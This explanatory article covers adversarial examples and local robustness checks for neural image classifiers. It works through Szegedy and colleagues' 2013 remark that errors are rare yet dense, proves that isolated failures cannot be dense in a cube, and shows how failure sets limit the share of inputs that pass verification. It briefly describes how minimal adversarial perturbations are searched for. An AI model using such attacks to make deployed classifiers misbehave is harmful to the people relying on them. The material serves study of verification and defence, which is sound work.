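# Can local robustness checks rule out failures that are isolated but found everywhere?

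## What is a local robustness check, and why might failures be rare yet everywhere?

A neural network that classifies images can score well on a test set of labelled images not used in training, yet give a wrong answer after a tiny change to almost any of them. Researchers call the changed images adversarial examples. A local robustness check tests for them around one input by establishing whether the network's answer stays the same everywhere within a small distance of that input.

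RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists an ordinarily trained network that correctly labels 94.78% of test images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. When an attacker may shift each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range, the network's accuracy falls to 0.0%. The best defended network on the list still labels 73.71% correctly under such attacks. Much smaller changes are often enough to cause errors. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, attacked several widely used networks on photographs of food, among other images. For an undefended ResNet-50 at 400×400 pixels, a typical change of about 0.0013 per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, or a third of one brightness step in an ordinary image file, made the network mislabel 90% of the images it had labelled correctly.

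So failures lie close to nearly every test image but hardly ever occur among the test images themselves. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tentatively suggested in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that the errors are extremely rare yet dense, like the rational numbers among the real numbers. Whether that could be true, and how useful a local check would be if it were, depends on some definitions.

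### What the check establishes

A classifier f takes an input x, a list of numbers such as pixel values, and returns one class from a fixed list. A neural network uses a continuous score function to give each class a number, and returns the class with the highest score. The margin at x is the highest score minus the second highest. The failure set F is the set of all inputs with f(x) ≠ c(x), where c(x) is the true label of x. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses the same set because it lets one study the geometry of the errors separately from the details of training.

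Most work in the field uses one of two distances. The l2 distance is the straight-line distance, ‖x − x′‖₂ = √(Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²). The l∞ distance (read "l-infinity") is the largest change to any single number, ‖x − x′‖∞ = maxᵢ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|. The two can rank the same changes differently. Take a 28×28 grey image, with 784 pixel values between 0 and 1. Turning one black pixel white moves the image by 1 in either distance. Shifting every pixel by 0.06 moves it by 0.06 in l∞ but by 0.06 × √784 ≈ 1.7 in l2. The ball of radius ε around x is the set of all inputs within distance ε of x.

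The check at x with radius ε is then a single condition:

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, f(x′) = f(x).

Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, call this local robustness, and any x′ that breaks it is an adversarial example. Global robustness requires the same condition at every x. A certificate is a proof that the condition holds, meaning that the prediction stays the same throughout the ball. Programs that search for such proofs are called verifiers, and a yearly competition tests them. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a typical task as one network, one input image, one ε and a time limit. The verifier may prove the property, produce a counterexample, or end with no answer. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, no answer earns nothing,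 and a wrong result loses 150.

Izza and Marques-Silva also give a classifier small enough to check by hand. It takes a single number x and learned from five labelled points: 0, 0.3 and 0.4 in class 0, and 0.7 and 1 in class 1. It returns 1 when 0.932x − 0.647 is at least zero, so the answer changes at about x = 0.69. If that expression is class 1's score and class 0 always scores zero, the margin is about 0.28 at x = 1 and only 0.005 at x = 0.7. A ball on the number line is an interval, so the check at x = 1 with ε = 0.3 covers 0.7 to 1.3. It passes because the answer is 1 throughout that interval. The check at x = 0.7 fails with ε = 0.1, and 0.65 is a counterexample.

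### Stable answers and correct answers

A certificate shows that an answer is stable, but the answer may still be wrong. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) state explicitly in *Lipschitz Thinking* that if a model is confidently wrong at x, the certificate shows only that it stays wrong nearby.

The little classifier shows two ways this can happen. Suppose the true label switches from 0 to 1 at x = 0.55, which is consistent with the five training points. F is then the stretch from 0.55 to about 0.69, where the right answer is 1 but the classifier returns 0. A check at x = 0.6 with ε = 0.04 passes even though every point in the ball is a failure. A check at x = 0.5 with ε = 0.1 also passes. The classifier is right at the centre of that ball, but the true label changes inside it, so the points from 0.55 to 0.6 are failures.

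A passed check therefore rules out failures in a ball only if the answer at x is right and the true label is constant throughout the ball. Researchers can verify the first condition because test inputs come with labels, which is why they usually report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs at which a classifier is both correct and stable at radius ε. The second condition is an assumption about the world that no computation on the network can confirm.

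Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call it the proximity assumption and take it to hold, almost always, for small changes. They also distinguish three definitions of an adversarial example x′ near x which the literature tends to blur:

- the prediction changes, f(x′) ≠ f(x);
- the prediction is wrong at x′ itself, f(x′) ≠ c(x′), which puts x′ in F;
- the prediction at x′ differs from the true label of the original, f(x′) ≠ c(x).

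These two conditions are the same when f is right at x and the label does not change between x and x′. In practice, they nearly coincide for accurate classifiers and small ε. They can differ when ε is large, because the ball may well include images that a person would label differently from x.

If the answer at x is right and the correct label is constant across the ball, a point in the ball is a failure exactly when the answer there differs from the answer at x. A check is sound if it never passes a ball that contains a failure. It is complete if, given enough time, it passes every ball that is free of failures. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the same definitions in terms of truth, so that a sound verifier reports only true properties as true and a complete verifier reports every true property as true. Neither soundness nor completeness is worth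 much alone, because a program that rejects every ball is sound and one that passes every ball is complete. The competition's 150-point penalty applies to false alarms as well as false proofs, but a verifier can always avoid it by giving no answer.

### Rare and everywhere

The comparison with the rational numbers comes from topology, the branch of mathematics that studies nearness. The terms below apply in any number of dimensions, but the examples use the number line.

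| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated point | A member of a set with some ball around it that holds no other member of the set | 0, in the set made up of 0 and all numbers from 1 to 2 |
| Discrete set | A set whose members are all isolated points of it | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on |
| Closure | A set together with every point that has members of the set arbitrarily close to it | The closure of 1, 1/2, 1/3, … includes 0 as well |
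| Dense | Said of a set whose closure is the whole space, so that every ball contains a member | The rational numbers, meaning all fractions of whole numbers |
| Nowhere dense | Said of a set whose closure contains no ball | The whole numbers |
| Measure | Length, area or volume generalised to any dimension, or the probability that a random input falls in a set | The numbers from 0 to 1/4 have measure 1/4; the rationals have measure 0 |

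Every point in a set can be isolated even if no minimum distance separates them all. In the set 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, every point has a gap around it, but the gaps shrink towards zero as the points approach 0, so no single radius isolates every point.

A set can be negligible in size and still turn up everywhere, as the rational numbers do. A number picked at random between 0 and 1 is rational with probability zero, yet every interval, however short, contains rationals. Here "rare" means that the set has measure zero, and "everywhere" means that its closure is the whole space.

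### The 2013 experiments and the density remark

Szegedy and colleagues set out to find the smallest change that would make a network return a chosen wrong label. For an image x with pixel values between 0 and 1 and a wrong label l, they wanted the change r with the smallest l2 length such that f(x + r) = l and every pixel of x + r stays between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly is hard. They instead minimised

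c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l),

where the loss is low when the network favours l, and the constant c sets how heavily the size of the change counts. They ran L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method, in a form that keeps the pixels within their limits, and searched over c for a small change that still produced the label l. The result need not be the smallest such change. (The idea was in the air: as Brau and colleagues recount, Biggio and colleagues had independently framed the evasion of a classifier as a minimisation problem.)

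Most of the numbers come from MNIST, a set of 28×28 images of handwritten digits. Distortion is the root-mean-square change per pixel. In one experiment, three small networks, each trained on 30,000 images, misclassified about 2% of the test images. The search found changes with an average distortion of about 0.06 that raised the error to 100%. With random Gaussian noise of the same size, the error was 2.2% to 2.6%, and with noise of 0.1 it was 2.6% to 2.8%, barely higher than with no noise.

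The contrast is starker on training images. For two other networks, distortions found by search made every image fail, with average sizes of 0.058 and 0.065. Noise of 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of 0.3, about five times the size of those distortions, caused errors on 5% and 4.3% of the images.

The same thing happened beyond MNIST with AlexNet, a much larger network for photographs. The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065, and AlexNet labels all the altered pictures shown in the paper "ostrich". The paper reports finding such an example for every sample on every network studied. Some examples also carried over between networks, so these errors are not just an accident of one training run. Changes made for one network, when enlarged to 0.1, caused 43% errors in a network trained on entirely different images, compared with 2.7% for noise of that size.

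The noise results are decent evidence that failures take up little of the space around a typical image. The paper describes them as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling rarely hits. In the closing discussion, the authors ask how images that look just like ordinary ones can confuse a network that generalises so well. Their possible explanation is that the set of such errors has extremely low probability, so that a test set rarely or never contains one, and yet is "dense (much like the rational numbers)", so that one lies near virtually every test case. They add that they do not have a deep understanding of how often such errors appear, and leave the question to future research. The paper neither proves density nor tests for it experimentally.

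Taken literally, the remark goes well beyond the measurements. If F were dense, every ball would contain a failure, however small its radius, so arbitrarily small changes could cause an error at any input. The MNIST search found errors at an average distortion of 0.06, or about 1.7 in l2 distance, though there may be closer ones, since the search was approximate. This is evidence of failures near some thousands of images, not at every scale around every input. The claim that failures are rare is loose too. The rationals have measure exactly zero, whereas finding no errors in a finite number of noisy images shows only that errors are uncommon. Later researchers measured directly where failures lie.

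### Isolation is a separate idea

Szegedy and colleagues claimed that the errors are dense, but did not say that they are isolated. Their comparison to the rational numbers suggests the errors are not isolated, because every interval around a rational number contains other rational numbers. The word "pocket" also suggests a region rather than a single point.

The two ideas have since been confused with each other. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) conclude that their measurements contradict the hypothesis, which they attribute to the 2013 paper, that adversarial examples are isolated. They also write that adversarial examples occupy "dense regions" of input space, where "dense" seems to have its everyday sense of crowded. In the topological sense, a dense set need not be crowded, since the rationals are dense in the real numbers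 but have measure zero.

A failure is isolated if some ball around it contains no other failure. A set of failures is dense if every ball contains a failure. Whether one set can fit both descriptions is a question of topology that can be answered without training a network.

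## Can every failure be isolated while failures are dense?

A dense set of failures cannot include even one isolated failure if the inputs are all of R^d, the space of all lists of d numbers, or a cube in it. For instance, the 28×28 grey images with pixel values between 0 and 1 fill a cube with d = 784. (In a cube, "ball" means the part of the ball that lies inside the cube.)

### One isolated failure is enough

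Suppose x is an isolated failure. Then for some radius r, the ball of radius r around x contains no other failure. Any smaller radius also works, so we can take r to be at most the side length of the cube. We can then change one coordinate of x by r/2 to get a new input y in the cube, because x has at least half a side length free in one direction along that coordinate.

Any input z within r/3 of y is at most r/2 + r/3 = 5r/6 from x, so z lies in the ball around x. It is also at least r/2 − r/3 = r/6 from x, so z is not x. Since x is the only failure in that ball, z is not a failure. The ball of radius r/3 around y therefore contains no failures, so F is not dense.

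The argument holds in any number of dimensions and for both l2 and l∞. If an isolated failure has no other failure within 0.06, a ball of radius 0.02 centred 0.03 away from it contains no failures.

*The Cantor Set Before Cantor* (Scoville, 2016) reprints parts of an 1874 paper in which the mathematician H. J. S. Smith made a closely related point about the number line. If every segment, however short, contains at least one point of a set, then every segment contains infinitely many. If a segment contained only finitely many, some shorter segment inside it would contain none. An isolated point lies in a segment that contains no other point of the set, so a dense set has no isolated points.

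The rationals pass this test because none of them is isolated. Having no isolated points is necessary for density but not sufficient. The rationals between 0 and 1 have no isolated points either, but they are not dense in the whole real line because none of them lies between 2 and 3.

### A set of isolated failures leaves clean balls everywhere

The proof so far gives a clean ball near one isolated failure. If every failure is isolated, then every ball B contains a clean ball. To see this, consider the ball with the same centre as B and half the radius. If this smaller ball holds no failure, it is itself a clean ball inside B. If it holds a failure x, then x is isolated, so some ball around x lies inside B and holds no other failure, and the r/3 argument gives a clean ball there. The closure of F therefore contains no ball, which means that a discrete set is nowhere dense.

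*Dimension theory for the asymptotic couple of the field of logarithmic transseries* (2025), a paper in mathematical logic, proves the same result in an appendix for any space that has no isolated points and in which single points are closed. The converse is false, as an example in Smith's paper shows. The set of all sums 1/a + 1/b, where a and b are positive whole numbers, is nowhere dense. But it contains 1/2 (as 1/4 + 1/4), which is not isolated because 1/2 + 1/b gets arbitrarily close to 1/2 as b grows.

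Combining finitely many kinds of isolated failure cannot make failures dense. A classifier with ten classes can go wrong in 90 ways, one for each pair of a true label and a different answer. If the failures of each kind form a discrete set, their union is nowhere dense, though it may not be discrete. For example, {0} and {1, 1/2, 1/3, …} are each discrete, but 0 is not isolated in their union. Oxtoby's *Measure and Category* (1971) gives the proof for the line, and the same reasoning works with balls in place of intervals. Any interval contains a shorter one that misses the first set, which contains a still shorter one that misses the second, and so on until one misses every set. This argument works only for finitely many sets. The rationals are a union of infinitely many single points, each nowhere dense, and they are dense.

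"Isolated" can also describe whole regions of failures. Suppose one pocket of failures is surrounded by a failure-free margin, however narrow. If the closure of the pocket is not the whole space, some of the margin lies outside that closure and contains a ball with no failures, so F is again not dense. Pockets can be dense only if other pockets come arbitrarily close to the edge of each one.

### Spaces where isolated points can be dense

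The proof used one fact about ordinary space, that an input always has other inputs arbitrarily close to it. Without that fact the answer can change. A set is open if each of its members has a ball around it lying wholly inside the set, and closed if it equals its own closure. (Where there is no distance, topologists specify directly which sets are open.) The general result concerns any space in which every single point is a closed set, which includes every space with a distance:

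a discrete set D is dense exactly when D consists of all the isolated points of the space and those points are dense.

One direction is immediate, since the right-hand condition includes density. For the other, suppose that D is discrete and dense, and let d be a member of D. Some open set V contains d and no other member of D. Because single points are closed, removing d from V leaves an open set, and this set contains no member of D. A dense set meets every nonempty open set, so the remaining set must be empty. V therefore contains only d, which makes d an isolated point of the whole space. Conversely, if p is an isolated point of the space, then {p} is open, so D meets it and p belongs to D.

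Mizar, a library of computer-checked proofs, contains a slightly different form of the central step. In a space where single points are closed, a discrete set is open in its closure. If its closure is the whole space, the set is open in the whole space, and each of its members is an isolated point of that space.

Every failure can be isolated while failures are dense. Suppose the space consists only of the numbers 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, and the classifier fails at every 1/n and succeeds at 0. Each 1/n is an isolated point of this space, although 0 is not, so every failure is isolated. The failures are also dense, because every ball contains one, including every ball around 0. On the full number line, the same failures are still isolated but no longer dense, since none of them lies strictly between 1/3 and 1/2. Density depends on which inputs count as possible, so a finite set of inputs, such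 as all digital images of a given size, needs separate treatment.

The condition on single points is needed. In a space with two points, a and b, whose only open sets are the empty set and the whole space, the set containing just a is discrete and dense, yet the space has no isolated points. No distance between a and b could give these open sets, so the example has no bearing on images.

Ordinary space has no isolated points. Topospaces' *Connected and T1 with at least two points implies dense-in-itself*, an entry in an online topology reference, shows this for any connected space that has more than one point and in which single points are closed (the "T1" condition). Such spaces include R^d, cubes, spheres and many others. A space is connected if it cannot be divided into two nonempty open parts that do not overlap. An isolated point would divide the space in this way, into itself and everything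 else. So the incompatibility remains if the inputs are restricted to a curved surface inside the cube, provided that the surface is connected and has more than one point.

### How close isolated failures can come

Isolated failures can be numerous and close together, but the set of them always has measure zero. If we shrink the clear ball around each failure to a third of its radius, no two of the shrunken balls overlap, because otherwise one failure would lie inside another's original ball. Each shrunken ball contains a point with rational coordinates. There are only countably many such points, meaning that they fit in a single endless list, so the failures fit in a list too. *On the variety of Euclidean point sets* (Kuba, 2020) notes this for the line. For any ε > 0, we can cover the first failure on the list with a ball of volume at most ε/2, the second with one of volume at most ε/4,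 and so on, for a total volume of at most ε. Since ε can be as small as we like, the failures have measure zero, and an input drawn uniformly at random from the cube hits one with probability zero.

The closure of a set includes its limit points, which are points that have other members of the set arbitrarily close to them. Any infinite set in a cube has at least one limit point. If the set is discrete, that limit point is not a member, since a member with others arbitrarily close would not be isolated. So a classifier with infinitely many failures in a cube, all of them isolated, must give the right answer at some input that has failures arbitrarily close to it. Examples best show how many such inputs there can be.

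**(a) One failure in each gap of the Cantor set.** The Cantor set is what remains of the interval from 0 to 1 after removing its middle third, without the endpoints, then doing the same to each remaining piece, forever. After n stages the remaining length is (2/3)^n, which shrinks to zero, so the Cantor set has measure zero. Oxtoby explains that it is nevertheless uncountable, meaning that no list, even an endless one, can include all its members. These are the numbers from 0 to 1 that can be written in base three without the digit 1. Replacing each digit 2 with 1 and reading the results in base two gives every number from 0 to 1.

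We can put a failure at the midpoint of each gap in the Cantor set, starting with 1/2, then 1/6 and 5/6, then 1/18, 5/18, 13/18 and 17/18. Each failure is isolated because its gap contains no other. After n stages of the construction, any point p of the Cantor set lies in a piece of length 1/3^n. The next gap opens in the middle of that piece, so there is a failure within 1/3^n of p. This holds for every n, so p is in the closure of the set of failures. The closure therefore contains the whole Cantor set and is uncountable, even though there are only countably many failures.

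Gómez (2007), in *An explicit set of isolated points in R with uncountable closure*, gives a version that needs no gaps, because the usual examples are hard to picture. Its members are the numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary expansions have finitely many 1s, with the last 1 alone and all earlier 1s in pairs separated by zeros. Both 1/2 (0.1 in binary) and 13/16 (0.1101) qualify. Each member is isolated. For example, the interval from 7/16 to 3/4 contains no member except 1/2. The limit points include the uncountably many numbers whose 1s continue forever in such pairs, such as 6/7 ≈ 0.857, which is 0.110110110… in binary. Cutting that expansion off after the first 1 of each pair gives the members 0.1, 0.1101, 0.1101101 and so on (about 0.5, 0.813 and 0.852 in decimal), which approach 6/7.

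**(b) One failure in each gap of a fat Cantor set.** In example (a) the closure is uncountable but still has length zero. Smaller gaps change that. At stage n, remove 2^(n−1) gaps of length 0.02/4^n, one from the middle of each remaining piece. The first gap has length 0.005 and runs from 0.4975 to 0.5025. The two at the next stage have length 0.00125 each. Stage n removes 2^(n−1) × 0.02/4^n = 0.01/2^n in all, and the total over all stages is

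0.01 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 0.01.

The points that are never removed form a fat Cantor set with total length 0.99. It contains no interval, because after n stages every remaining piece is shorter than 1/2^n.

As before, the failures are the midpoints of the gaps. Each is isolated, and together they have length zero. But after n stages, a number that is never removed lies in a piece shorter than 1/2^n with a failure at its centre, so there are failures arbitrarily close to it. The closure of the set of failures has length 0.99. If you pick a number at random between 0 and 1, the probability that it is a failure is zero, but the probability that every ball around it contains a failure is 99%.

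The 99% figure is arbitrary. Replacing 0.02 with 0.0002 would give the closure a length of 0.9999. The length can never reach 1, because a nowhere dense closure leaves out some interval of positive length. Gómez also sketches an older construction with the same effect, in which open intervals of total length less than one cover all the rationals between 0 and 1, no two intervals overlap or share an endpoint, and one point is chosen from each. The closure consists of the uncovered part and the chosen points, which add no length. Gómez leaves the chosen points out of the description.

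**(c) Rows of failures above an edge.** In the unit square, put failures at the points (k/n, 1/n) for every positive whole number n and every k from 0 to n. Row n is at height 1/n and has n + 1 points, spaced 1/n apart. The next row down is 1/n − 1/(n+1) = 1/(n(n+1)) lower, and no other failure is closer than that, so every failure is isolated. The first hundred rows contain 5,150 failures, and those in row 100 have no other failure within about 0.0001.

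For any point (x, 0) on the bottom edge, row n has a failure at height 1/n and within 1/(2n) of x horizontally, so its distance from the point is at most about 1.12/n. This distance shrinks to zero as n grows, so the closure of the set of failures contains the entire bottom edge, even though no failure lies on the edge itself. Much of the rest of the square is free of failures, and the closure as a whole has area zero.

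If only the points on that edge were realistic images, each of them would have failures arbitrarily close to it, and every failure would still be isolated. This condition is much weaker than density in the whole space, but it may be closer to what Szegedy and colleagues had in mind, since they wrote of errors near virtually every test case.

These examples are typical. Kuba proves that any closed, bounded set on the line that contains at least two points and no interval is exactly the set of limit points of some discrete set. The proof fills each gap with two sequences of points, one running towards each end. A similar construction works in a cube of any dimension. Let A be a nonempty closed subset of the cube that contains no ball. For each n, choose finitely many points of A so that every point of A is within 1/n of one of them, then place a failure outside A within 1/n of each chosen point.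 Each failure is isolated because it is some positive distance from A, and all but finitely many of the others are within half that distance of A. The limit points of the failures are exactly the points of A. For 28×28 images, A could be all those whose first pixel value belongs to the fat Cantor set of example (b). Isolated failures would then come arbitrarily close to every image in a set that makes up 99% of the cube's volume.

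### Measure and density come apart

The two kinds of smallness are easy to confuse. In *The Difference between Measure Zero and Empty Interior*, Leinster (2010) reports that his mental images of a set of measure zero and a set containing no ball were "about the same", and that he hadn't known a closed, bounded set of positive measure can contain no ball. Math3ma's *Two Ways to be Small* likens a nowhere dense set to a spider's web, then gives the fat Cantor set as an example with positive measure. The comparison fits example (b) poorly, because the nowhere dense set there takes up 99% of the interval.

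Density also doesn't determine volume. A dense set can have measure zero, as the rationals do, or it can consist of solid regions with a small total volume. If the classifier in example (b) fails throughout every gap, not only at its midpoint, the failures are intervals with a total length of 0.01. They are dense because the remaining points contain no interval. No two gaps touch, but none has a clear margin around it, since smaller and smaller gaps accumulate at both of its ends.

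That arrangement fits the 2013 description of dense, low-probability pockets fairly well, so the description is at least consistent, whether or not any trained network behaves this way. However, failures cannot all be isolated if they are dense.

| Sense of "large" | What it requires | Can a discrete set of failures in a cube reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Topological | A failure in every ball, or at least in every ball within some region | No, because every ball contains a clean ball |
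| By measure | Positive length, area or volume | The failures themselves never do; their closure can fill any share of the cube short of the whole, as in (b) |
| Near the data | Failures arbitrarily close to every realistic input | Yes, if the closure of the realistic inputs contains no ball, as in (c); otherwise no |

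## What does a passed check rule out?

If a sound check passes at x with radius ε, the answer at x is right, and the true label is constant across the ball of radius ε around x, then the ball contains no failures. Failures therefore cannot accumulate at any point inside it. So if isolated failures lie arbitrarily close to x, a sound check there cannot pass, even though the failures have measure zero.

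### A clean ball avoids the closure

The open ball of radius δ around x is the set of inputs at a distance strictly less than δ from x, so it leaves out the surface. The central fact is this:

an open ball contains no member of F exactly when it contains no member of the closure of F.

One direction is immediate, since F is part of its closure. For the other, suppose the ball contains a point p of the closure, at distance s from x. Since s is less than δ, we can take a smaller ball of radius δ − s around p, which lies inside the original. Every ball around a point of the closure contains a failure, so the smaller ball contains one, and so does the original.

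The proof works for any distance, any number of dimensions and any failure set. For example, suppose the failures are the midpoints of the gaps in the Cantor set. The number 1/4 belongs to the Cantor set and is not a failure, but 5/18, about 0.028 away, and 13/54, about 0.009 away, both are. Later gaps contain failures arbitrarily close to 1/4, so every sound check there fails, whatever its radius.

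Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues (2022), in *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*, give the same fact in terms of neighbourhoods. For a set X and a distance δ > 0, they write B(X, δ) for all the points that lie closer than δ to some member of X. If X̄ is the closure of X, then

X ⊆ X̄ ⊆ B(X, δ) = B(X̄, δ).

If F is the set of failures, B(F, δ) is the set of inputs whose open ball of radius δ contains a failure. The equation therefore means that F and its closure make the check fail at exactly the same inputs. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a set and its closure are indistinguishable in the presence of imprecision. They add that the closure of a set X is the intersection of the neighbourhoods B(X, δ) over all δ > 0, so the closure of F is exactly the set of inputs where the check fails at every positive radius.

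Two classifiers can pass exactly the same local robustness checks and have very different error rates. Suppose one fails only at the midpoints of the gaps in the fat Cantor set, and the other fails at those midpoints and on the set itself. On uniformly drawn inputs, the first is wrong with probability zero and the second is wrong 99% of the time. The second failure set is the closure of the first, so an open ball contains failures of one classifier exactly when it contains failures of the other. An ordinary labelled test set would distinguish them within a few examples.

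### Where the idea comes from

The observation reached neural networks from the study of hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden jumps, as a bouncing ball does. In *Safe & Robust Reachability Analysis of Hybrid Systems*, Moggi, Farjudian and colleagues (2017) wanted to compute which states such a system can reach, without missing any because of small errors in the model. In one of their examples, a quantity decays towards 0 and would jump to a maximum M if it got there. If it starts at a value m between 0 and M, it comes arbitrarily close to 0 but never reaches it, so an exact analysis lists only the values above 0 and up to m. Their "safe" analysis also includes the limit point 0 and everything the system could reach from there, which gives the whole range from 0 to M. This larger set may raise false alarms, but the smaller one relies on the quantity never reaching 0,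 and no real model is accurate enough to guarantee that.

The "main point" of *System Analysis and Robustness* (Moggi, Farjudian and Taha, 2019) is that imprecision makes a set indistinguishable from its closure. Moggi and colleagues also relate their definition to earlier models of noise in hybrid systems. They note an exception: if all the points of a space are at least some fixed distance apart, a small enough imprecision has no effect, and every set is its own closure. Zhou and colleagues, including Farjudian, applied the framework to neural networks. In *Robustness Analysis via Horofunction Compactification*, Bennett and Farjudian (2026) start from the same observation but extend the method to infinite-dimensional spaces.

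### When the surface touches the closure

Most local robustness checks use closed balls, which include the surface, and there the equivalence can break down. Write dist(x, F) for the distance from x to the failure set, meaning the largest number that no failure is closer than. A closed-ball check of radius ε behaves as follows, assuming it is sound and complete:

- if dist(x, F) > ε, it passes;
- if dist(x, F) < ε, it fails;
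- if dist(x, F) = ε, it fails only if some failure lies at distance exactly ε.

*The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) gives an example using the set of numbers greater than 0 and at most 1. If these numbers are the failures, a check centred exactly ε from the failure set can either pass or fail. The closed ball around −ε runs from −2ε to 0 and contains no failure, so the check passes, although 0 is in the closure of the failure set. The closed ball around 1 + ε starts at 1, which is a failure, so the check there fails.

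Open balls leave no borderline case at distance exactly ε. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, prove that the open balls of radius ε around the members of a set together cover exactly the points less than ε away from the set. Closed balls also cover all of those points, but may or may not cover points at distance exactly ε. They chose open balls partly for this reason.

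A passed closed-ball check still rules out points of the closure everywhere in the ball except on its surface, because the open ball of the same radius lies inside the closed one. The surface seldom affects the share of inputs that pass, because the points at distance exactly ε from any set in R^d have measure zero, as Pydi and Jog prove. To see why, let x be such a borderline point and p a nearest point of the closure. For any r up to ε, move from x a distance r/2 towards p. The ball of radius r/3 around the new position contains only points closer than ε to the set. So a fixed fraction of every small ball around a borderline point contains no borderline points, which would be impossible if the borderline points had positive measure.

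If the inputs come from a distribution with a density, the borderline points therefore have probability zero, and open and closed balls give the same pass rate. The pass rates can differ for a finite test set or for data confined to a line, where every input might be borderline.

### One pass refutes density

If failures are dense, every ball contains one, so no sound check can pass at any input for any positive radius. So if a sound check passes at even one correctly classified input, and the true label is constant within the ball checked, that classifier's failures are not dense.

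A single passed check can rule out failures that are found everywhere. The one-number classifier of Izza and Marques-Silva passes a check at x = 1 with radius 0.3 because it returns class 1 everywhere from 0.7 to 1.3. If class 1 is the true label throughout that interval, the interval contains no failures, so the classifier's failures are not dense in the number line. One correct proof from a verifier can rule out dense failures in an image classifier in the same way, but a search that finds no failure can't, since it may have missed one.

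The result covers only the classifier that passed, and it rules out only failures that are dense in the whole space. Failures could still be dense in a region outside the checked ball. Showing that they are nowhere dense would require showing that every ball contains a failure-free ball.

A finite number of failed checks cannot prove that failures are dense. A failed check at radius 0.01 shows that there is a failure within 0.01 of the input, but the check may still pass at radius 0.001, or there may be a failure-free ball just outside the region checked.

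The suggestion of Szegedy and colleagues can also be read as the weaker claim that failures come arbitrarily close to virtually every test input. One pass does not refute this, but a large number of passes does. If 60% of the test inputs pass a sound check at some positive radius, failures come arbitrarily close to at most 40% of them. If "close" instead means within a fixed distance, such as the 0.06 average distortion in the MNIST experiments, passes at smaller radii are no evidence against the claim.

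### The share of inputs that can pass

Leaving borderline cases aside, an input can pass at radius ε only if it lies farther than ε from every failure. For a random input X, the largest possible pass rate is therefore

P(dist(X, F) > ε).

*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) uses the same geometry. It relates a classifier's adversarial risk to the probability that an input lies within distance ε of a misclassified one, and defines adversarial robustness as one minus that risk.

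The formula above counts only true failures, but a related definition gives different numbers near the true boundary between classes. For each class y, *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) takes all the inputs where the classifier returns something other than y and expands that set by ε. An input of class y counts as an error if it falls in the expanded set. As Pydi and Jog note, even a perfect classifier can have a positive risk under such definitions, and a risk of zero requires the classes to be at least 2ε apart.

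**Failures in the gaps of the fat Cantor set.** Suppose inputs are drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 and the midpoint of each gap is a failure. The fat Cantor set contains 99% of the inputs, and each of these has failures arbitrarily close to it, so it cannot pass a check at any radius. The pass rate is therefore at most 1%.

We can calculate the exact pass rate. An input in a gap of length g passes only if it is more than ε from the midpoint, which is a failure, and more than ε from both ends, where failures from smaller gaps accumulate. This removes a length of 2ε around the midpoint and ε at each end, leaving g − 4ε if that is positive and nothing otherwise. At ε = 0.0005, the largest gap, of length 0.005, leaves 0.003. The next two gaps have length 0.00125, less than 4ε, so they and all smaller gaps leave nothing. Only 0.3% of inputs pass, and they all lie between 0.498 and 0.4995 or between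 0.5005 and 0.502.

| Radius ε | Gaps in which some inputs pass | Share of inputs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00125 or more | 0 | 0% |
| 0.0005 | 1 | 0.30% |
| 0.0001 | 3 | 0.63% |
| 0.00001 | 15 | 0.88% |

As ε shrinks, the share of inputs that pass approaches 1% but never exceeds it. So a classifier can be right with probability one, have only isolated failures, and still fail a sound check at more than 99% of inputs because of those failures.

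In general, as ε shrinks to zero, the pass rate approaches the probability that an input lies outside the closure of F. Zhou and colleagues describe the remaining inputs using a classifier's tightest robust approximation, which returns, at each input, every class that the classifier gives arbitrarily close to it. If a classifier on the interval from −1 to 1 returns one class up to and including 0 and another class above 0, the approximation returns both classes at 0 and a single class everywhere else. An answer is stable at some positive radius exactly when the approximation returns a single class. They prove that any classifier on a cube that uses more than one class has at least one input where the answer is not stable at any positive radius. They also observe that such inputs have measure zero in typical applications, but in the fat Cantor example they make up 99% of the interval.

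In the unit-square example, rows of failures above the bottom edge come arbitrarily close to every point on it. If all the data lie on that edge, no data point passes a robustness check at any positive radius.

In a variant of this example, the space extends below the square, and the data lie directly beneath it on a line 0.1 below the edge. Every failure is above the edge, so every input is more than 0.1 from each failure. All the data pass at every radius under 0.1, although there are infinitely many failures. At any radius over 0.1, all of them fail, because the ball has a point of the edge in its interior and so contains infinitely many failures. At exactly 0.1, a closed ball touches the edge but contains no failure, so every input passes. All the data are borderline at that radius, which is possible because they lie on a line and have no density in the plane.

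**Rare failures close to most inputs.** The volume of the failure set is a poor guide to the pass rate, especially in high dimensions. Suppose a classifier takes 28×28 images whose 784 pixel values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and fails whenever the average pixel value exceeds 0.524. The average has a standard deviation of about 0.0103, so only about 1% of images are failures. But adding 0.05 to every pixel, capping values at 1, turns about 99% of all images into failures. This moves an image by at most 1.4 in l2 distance, while two random images are typically about 11 apart. At most about 1% of images can therefore pass a check with an l2 radius of 1.4.

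This is an example of concentration of measure: in certain high-dimensional spaces, most points lie close to any set that is not too small. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe how several researchers have used it to argue that adversarial examples are inevitable. If the input distribution is concentrated, most correctly classified inputs lie near the error region, and the mean square change needed to reach that region shrinks as the dimension grows.

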